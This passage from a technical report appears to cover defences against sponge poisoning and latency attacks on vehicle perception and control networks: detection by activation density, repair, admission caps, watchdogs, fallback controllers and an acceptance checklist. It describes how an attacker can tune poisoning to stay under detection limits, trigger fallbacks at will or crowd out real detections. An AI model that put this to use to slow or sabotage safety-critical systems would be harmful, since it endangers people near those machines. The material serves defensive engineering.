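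A fixed limit is less reliable. Cinà and colleagues report each network's energy use as a share of what it would use without zero-skipping. In their main tests, all the clean networks were below 0.77 and all the poisoned ones above 0.81, so a limit of 0.8 would have separated them. But an attacker who knew the limit could choose a smaller λ. VGG16 started at 0.627 on faces, so the attack could have raised its energy use by about 26% without reaching 0.8.

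The tester should compare densities layer by layer as well as overall. In te Lintelo and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, sponge poisoning increased the share of positive activations by 10 to 50% in every layer. SkipSponge affected only some layers, sometimes by just a few percentage points, so its effect could easily fall within the normal variation between clean models. Missing such a small change is less of a concern, because it can add only a little running time.

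Density can reveal tampering, but only timing the model on the vehicle's computer can show whether the tampering causes a significant delay. The timing rules for sponge examples apply here too. On hardware that doesn't skip zeros, the tester can also compare the delivered model's running time with that of a copy with random weights, which requires no retraining. A plain network of fixed size should take almost the same time whatever its weights are, so a large difference would suggest that the delivered model contains extra computation or that the hardware does take advantage of zeros after all.

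None of these comparisons will find a backdoor if the trigger is absent from the test images. The tester can also search for slow inputs on both models and compare the slowest ones found. If the search finds inputs that slow only the delivered model, that model deserves a closer look. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the search might never try the trigger pattern.

### Repairing a suspicious model

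Cinà and colleagues tried to repair poisoned networks by training them further with the sign of the extra term reversed, making the loss L + λE. The table shows energy use as a share of what the network would use without zero-skipping.

| Data and network | Clean | Poisoned | Repaired | Accuracy before and after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects, ResNet-18 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 90.9% → 90.4% |
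| Objects, VGG16 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 87.9% → 85.5% |
| Road signs, ResNet-18 | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 92.9% → 92.7% |
| Road signs, VGG16 | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 93.2% → 90.3% |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 | 78.1% → 78.0% |
| Faces, VGG16 | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 | 79.7% → 78.7% |

The repair worked very well on faces and poorly on road signs. It also needed many epochs, and after only a few the network still used too much energy or was less accurate than a clean one. Cinà and colleagues concluded that a full repair can take as many resources as training a new model, and that discarding the poisoned one is more cost-effective.

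Te Lintelo and colleagues tested cheaper repairs. Adding random noise to the weights of the convolutional layers achieved almost nothing. They then assumed a defender who knew how SkipSponge works, and lowered the biases by random amounts until accuracy fell by 5%. These are the increases in energy before and after that repair:

| Network and data | SkipSponge | Sponge poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
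| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 4.0% → 0.4% | 32.6% → 32.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% → 0.8% | 22.6% → 22.6% |
| ResNet-18, road signs | 3.6% → 2.0% | 13.6% → 12.9% |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 13.1% → 12.8% | 4.4% → 3.5% |

Lowering the biases removed much of SkipSponge's effect on these classifiers but did little to reduce the effect of sponge poisoning, which changes weights throughout the network. Further training with a strong penalty on large weights could remove the extra energy use from either attack, but only by making the network less accurate.

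#### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little to its answers. Hasan and colleagues tested it on the wearable-sensor networks they had poisoned, removing 10 to 50% of individual weights or whole neurons. They report that removing 10% of the neurons cut energy use and latency while keeping accuracy similar. Removing weights worked better overall than removing neurons.

The measurements are too weak to rely on. Hasan and colleagues ran the networks on a desktop computer with a powerful GPU instead of a wearable device. Their energy-tracking software, CodeCarbon, sometimes reported values at or near zero because the networks used too little energy for it to measure. They describe the differences in energy as marginal, and even the clean model's baseline varied between runs. Gu and colleagues summarise the result as a fall in energy overhead from about 4 times to about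 1.3 times, but readings this close to the software's detection limit can't support such a precise comparison.

The reported drop in latency from weight pruning is also hard to explain. Setting a weight to zero doesn't save time on ordinary GPU software, which still multiplies by it. Removing a whole neuron can save time because the layer becomes smaller, but this speeds up a clean network as well. A test of whether pruning undoes the attack would have to compare a pruned poisoned model with a clean model pruned by the same amount, on the hardware that will run the model.

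The poisoning in these tests was also easier to notice than an attacker would want. When Hasan and colleagues altered 10% of the training samples, test accuracy dropped significantly on both datasets, though it partly recovered when they altered more. Cinà and colleagues saw no comparable loss when they altered 5% or 15% of updates.

Pruning or retraining a policy can change its actions, so the developer has to repeat the driving and safety tests as well as the timing tests. These changes may also leave other tampering in place. Demontis and colleagues report in the current version of their survey that fine-tuning on clean data has not been enough to counter integrity attacks on reinforcement learning agents. If the checks give good reason to suspect a policy, the safest response is to train a new one with reviewed code and freshly installed software.

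## Limiting the delay

An engineer can protect a controller at run time by removing work that varies with the input, capping the variable work that remains, enforcing a deadline, and deciding in advance what the machine does if the controller misses it. Each step has a drawback even when nobody is attacking.

### Removing variable work

An attacker can't lengthen a stage that does the same work on every input. A developer can therefore switch off early exits, run the policy with software that doesn't skip zeros, and give an optimiser a fixed number of iterations. This removes the average time saving, so the early-exit network described earlier would take 10 ms on every image instead of averaging 4.25 ms. A developer who wants the saving to conserve battery power can keep the exits but reserve the full 10 ms in the schedule.

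Choosing a detector without non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes another variable stage. Such detectors can now run in real time on small computers, although *Can't Slow me Down* described them in 2024 as far from that speed. In the *TrackFlood* tests on a Jetson AGX Orin, Gu and colleagues found that when the perturbation was too weak to slow them, the detector and tracker together finished 99% of frames within 6 ms with YOLO26 and 19 ms with RT-DETR. The tracker's workload still varies, so it needs its own cap.

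A developer who has to keep NMS can train the detector to produce fewer false boxes. *Can't Slow me Down* presents Underload, a method that attacks the detector during training and concentrates on the background, where false boxes form most easily. On a Jetson Orin NX, it raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. It also made the detector less accurate when there was no attack, especially on driving scenes. YOLOv5s fell from 73.3 to 68.9 on a standard accuracy score for a general photo collection, and from 50.7 to 34.6 for driving scenes.

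Altering the image before detection can also remove false boxes. Schoof and colleagues cut NMS time by up to 90% on an attacked detector by randomly resizing images. Monteuuis and colleagues, who present EVADE in *Latency NMS Attacks*, report that three defences worked. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, two of these were JPEG compression and a program that cleans images. Nobody tested either defence against an attacker who knew about it. In the GateDrain study of a cloud service, attackers who accounted for the defence defeated all twelve simple image-processing methods tested.

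These methods, like pruning a poisoned network, reduce the work that known attacks cause, but none of them sets a maximum.

### Capping what enters each stage

A work budget is a fixed cap on how many items may enter a compute-heavy stage. It doesn't need to recognise an attack, which is an advantage because recognition can fail. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that ReasoningBomb, an attack on language models, got past three detection methods more than 98% of the time.

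Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit how many items enter a stage, from emission caps, which limit how many results leave it. Suppose an attack sends 19,200 non-overlapping boxes to NMS, the same number as the strongest Phantom Sponges pattern sent.

| Protection | Boxes compared | Comparisons | Boxes passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19,200 | 184 million | 19,200 |
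| Keep 300 results after NMS finishes | 19,200 | 184 million | 300 |
| Admit only the 1,000 most confident boxes | 1,000 | 0.5 million | 1,000 |

Only the admission cap limits the time NMS takes. Gu and colleagues note that the common software for YOLO detectors finishes all the comparisons before discarding the surplus boxes. If the software instead stopped as soon as it had kept 300 boxes, the emission cap could also save time in NMS, which would need at most about 5.8 million comparisons. Even without that change, the emission cap helps the tracker by reducing the number of boxes it receives.

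In one EVADE experiment, Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the maximum number of detections from 300 to 10, and the number of boxes under four attacks fell from 152–300 to 6–8. This setting caps the number of boxes the detector outputs, so the result doesn't show that NMS ran any faster.

#### Choosing the number

*Can't Slow me Down* relates the number of boxes to the time available. If C boxes enter NMS and R is the time left after the detector network has run, the requirement is

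aC² + bC < R,

where a is the time per pair for computing overlaps and b is the time per box for moving data between processors. Solving for C gives

C < (√(b² + 4aR) − b) / 2a.

The solution printed in the paper has a sign error, so it allows fewer boxes when more time is available. With the sign corrected and a = 0.000001 ms, b = 0.001 ms and R = 5 ms, the cap is about 1,790 boxes. Doubling R to 10 ms raises it to only about 2,700. An admission cap applies to every image, whereas Underload uses its limit as a training target for the average number of boxes, so a single image can still exceed it.

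#### What a cap can discard

Capping the number of boxes a detector passes on can discard real objects, such as a pedestrian. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues placed such a cap between the detector and the tracker. With RT-DETR, a cap of 10 boxes reduced the slowdown factor from 1.08 to 1.01 but kept only 42% of the detections on ordinary images. With YOLO26, which detects fewer objects, a cap of 5 reduced it from 1.17 to 1.03 and kept 67%. The cap itself took negligible time.

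An attacker can make the loss worse. If a cap admits the 20 most confident boxes and the attacker creates 30 false boxes with higher confidence than any real one, the cap discards every real box. A separate cap for each region of the image makes this harder, because false boxes in one region can't displace a pedestrian's box in another. However, a cap of three per region kept only 33% of RT-DETR's ordinary detections.

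A cap on new boxes also doesn't stop the tracker's memory from growing. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) put the caps inside the tracker in *TrackShield*. They limited the number of tracks and detections entering each of its three matching steps to roughly the 99th percentile seen on ordinary video, which allowed at most 564 comparisons per frame. When the tracker's workload looked abnormal, they also limited the number of new tracks and deleted tracks that were young or poorly matched. They tested the system against SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin.

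| Condition | Slowdown factor, whole pipeline | Mean tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack, no defence | 1.00 | 3.3 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 4.48 | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, limits on new tracks and deletion only | 2.09 | 44.2 ms | 100% |
| Attack, admission caps only | 1.30 | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, all measures | 1.15 | 6.3 ms | 0.7% |

The defence added about 1 ms per frame and lowered a standard tracking score on ordinary video from 57.6 to 56.5. A more sensitive alarm setting lowered the score to 17.4, because the system kept deleting real new tracks. Even with 0.7% of frames late, a controller taking 20 actions a second would act late about 500 times an hour.

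The more serious problem is the tracker's accuracy under attack. In a separate test, it missed 12,047 of the 12,075 labelled objects (99.8%) with the defence, compared with 68% without it. A controller would therefore have received its information on time, but with almost every object missing. Gu and colleagues designed the defence to preserve timing, not accuracy, and suggest that timely output gives a monitor the chance to respond. The controller needs a signal when a cap has removed something, so that it doesn't treat a truncated list as a clear path.

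The caps removed items on every attacked frame, but also on 11% of ordinary ones. If the caps were used as an alarm, that would mean about two false alarms a second at 20 frames a second. A developer who wants to use them this way should set them above the number of items in the busiest scene the machine is meant to handle.

#### Limiting generated text

Limiting the length of a text model's output also limits the work of generating it. An answer of N tokens takes roughly a + Nτ, as described earlier, so an answer due within T can have at most (T − a)/τ tokens. With T = 2 seconds, a = 0.5 seconds and τ = 0.066 seconds, the model can write 22 tokens.

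The software has to enforce this limit, because an instruction to be brief won't enforce it, as Han and colleagues showed with a road sign. A hard limit can cut off an answer just before it reaches a warning, so the controller should either treat a truncated answer as no answer or require the decision to come before the explanation.

### Enforcing a deadline

Caps limit the amount of work, but a computer can also be late because another program is using the processor or memory. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) gives a test that includes these delays:

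C_max + B_max + J_max < T_deadline ≤ T_c.

C_max is the longest time the computation takes, including input and output. B_max is the longest wait caused by other programs, J_max is the largest variation in when the computation starts, and T_c is the control period. A large model that can't meet this test can instead supply a short queue of future actions. The next set of actions must be ready, delivered and checked before the queue runs out.

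A watchdog is a timer that triggers a fallback action if the normal one isn't ready. It should run on a separate processor, or at a high enough priority that the slow computation can't delay it. It must also fire early enough for the fallback to act before the deadline. Stopping the late computation is a separate task, because a GPU can continue the abandoned work after the program stops waiting for it, and this can delay the next frame.

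Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple version of this protection. The developer measures how much time or energy natural inputs need and sets a cut-off, and any input that exceeds it produces an error message. The researchers thought this would often be enough to protect against battery drain. For real-time systems such as autonomous vehicles, they called for designing for worst-case performance, with a fallback way of driving if necessary.

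A cut-off also rejects some ordinary inputs. If the developer sets it at the 99.9th percentile, the corridor vehicle will reject about 72 ordinary frames an hour.

A watchdog also reduces the delay an attacker needs to cause a disruption. The second version of the corridor vehicle normally has an action ready to send after 30.5 ms. If its watchdog fires at 44 ms, an extra 13.5 ms triggers the fallback, while missing the 50 ms deadline would take an extra 17.5 ms. An attacker who can add 13.5 ms can choose when the vehicle abandons its normal controller, so the fallback must be safe even if the attacker triggers it repeatedly and at moments of their choosing.

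### Choosing the fallback action

| Fallback | Where it can work | Where it is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the last action | Slow or naturally stable machines, for a short time | Balancing robots, and vehicles in a bend or close to people |
| Switch to a simple backup controller | Machines that a few fast sensors can keep safe | Any machine whose backup shares the slowed computer or detector |
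| Stop safely | Slow ground vehicles in places where they can stand still | Aircraft, balancing robots and vehicles in fast traffic |

Holding the last action is the easiest option to build, and a policy trained with delays may tolerate it for longer. But it can turn a correction into an error, as in the earlier steering example. The motors also keep receiving commands, so the failure is easy to miss. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) notes that a continuous supply of actions doesn't establish that the actions are fresh or safe.

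The Simplex architecture combines a fast but unproven controller, a simpler trusted one and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that the switching rule has to be designed for each system. The monitor must switch while the trusted controller can still recover, so it may need to predict the machine's motion. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes methods that make this prediction within the available computing time. The time budget must therefore include the prediction.

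*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning. The system switches to a rule-based controller once the delay exceeds a time t. A short t is safer, but the system then loses the agent's smoother and more efficient driving more often. The researchers use a mathematical model of the system to find the t that gives the best performance while meeting fixed safety requirements.

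Two features of the design limit its use against sponge attacks. In the basic version, the clock covers the wait for an observation but not the agent's own computation, so covering a slowed policy would require a second timer. The design also assumes that delays are random, so a setting that is safe when long delays are rare may be unsafe when an attacker causes them repeatedly.

Switching back to the fast controller is another weak point. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes doing this once the system is safe and stable. A watchdog needs only a clock to detect lateness, but judging whether the machine is safe requires sensors, which an attacker may also be able to influence. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), earlier work on imperfect monitors assumes random errors rather than deliberately corrupted inputs.

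If the vehicle requires two seconds of on-time actions before switching back from the backup controller, an attacker can keep it in backup mode by triggering the fallback once every two seconds. But if it switches back immediately, the attacker can make it alternate rapidly between controllers.

Stopping the motors suits the corridor vehicle, but it would make a drone fall. Shumailov and colleagues cite draft safety standards under which a confused self-driving car slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver. Stopping in fast traffic could still cause a collision. In the city simulation by Xu and colleagues, most collisions happened while the robot was waiting for a decision.

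### Why a passed test is not a bound

The worst-case execution time is the longest time the computation can take over all permitted inputs and hardware states. The longest time measured in a test, called the observed maximum, can be lower because the test may have missed the slowest input or the least favourable hardware state.

Shumailov and colleagues calculated an upper limit on activation density for the image networks they tested. They started with the full range of every pixel and worked out the range of every internal value, layer by layer. They counted a value as always zero only if zero was the only number in its range. These densities cover the whole network, so they are higher than those measured after ReLU alone.

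| Network | Natural images | Highest found by attack | Calculated limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.998 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.829 |

For DenseNet-121, the search almost reached the limit. For ResNet-18, either the search missed denser images or no single image can make all those values non-zero. A designer who needs a guarantee has to plan for 0.981.

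Even this limits only density. Proving a limit on running time also requires analyzing the software, its scheduling and the hardware. Gu and colleagues explain in their survey that this is especially difficult on GPUs, where caches, changing clock speeds and competing programs all affect running time.

Admission caps alone may not limit total tracking time. In the *TrackShield* test that used only these caps, mean tracking time was 12.6 ms over the measured frames, and the number of comparisons had a proven limit. But the number of stored tracks was still growing when the test ended, and the tracker does some work for every stored track, so a longer test could have given a higher time. In another tracker, Gu and colleagues found that the caps worked but tracking still took 10.9 seconds per frame, because an uncapped step that compares objects' appearance came first.

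When a full proof isn't possible, an engineer can prove a limit on the work and then measure how long that much work takes. This is stronger than timing recorded scenes, but the time is still measured rather than proven. The watchdog covers the cases that the measurements missed.

### Acceptance checklist for the corridor vehicle

These limits are for the second version of the vehicle, which has a 50 ms control period. They illustrate the method and would need adjusting for the real hardware.

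| Stage | Limit on the work | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image preparation | One image of fixed size | 6 ms |
| Detector network | Fixed size, no early exits | 21 ms |
| Non-maximum suppression | 500 boxes admitted | 4 ms |
| Tracking | 40 tracks and 30 detections admitted to matching, 60 tracks stored | 6 ms |
| Policy network | Fixed size | 1 ms |
| Waiting for other programs | No unplanned programs | 3 ms |
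| Variation in starting time | None | 2 ms |
| Sending the command | One message | 3 ms |
| **Total** | | **46 ms** |

The vehicle passes if it meets all of these conditions:

1. **Full load.** Every stage stays within its time limit for three hours (216,000 frames) at its maximum permitted work, with the computer hot and all its usual programs running.
2. **Overload.** The limits still hold when the tester sends all 25,200 possible boxes to the NMS cap and 500 detections per frame to the tracker. The number of stored tracks never exceeds 60.
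3. **Watchdog.** The timer fires 44 ms after the observation arrives. When the tester freezes the policy program, the fallback command reaches the motors within 49 ms in every trial.
4. **Fallback.** A frame counts as bad if its action is late or a cap has removed anything. After one bad frame, the vehicle holds its last command. After two in a row, or four in any 20, a backup controller with its own processor and distance sensors steers the vehicle while braking at 2 metres per second squared.
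5. **Stopping distance.** At 2 metres per second, the vehicle stops within 1.3 metres of where it was when a person stepped out, even if every later frame is bad. This allows 0.3 metres before the brakes act and 1 metre of braking.
6. **Return to normal.** The policy regains control only after 40 good frames in a row. The operator accepts that an attacker may be able to keep the vehicle stationary, and confirms that it can safely stand anywhere on its route.
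7. **False alarms.** Recordings of the busiest permitted scenes trigger the backup controller less than once an hour.
8. **Attack test.** White-box attacks on the detector and tracker cause no result outside these limits. The tester repeats the whole checklist after any change to the weights, software or hardware.
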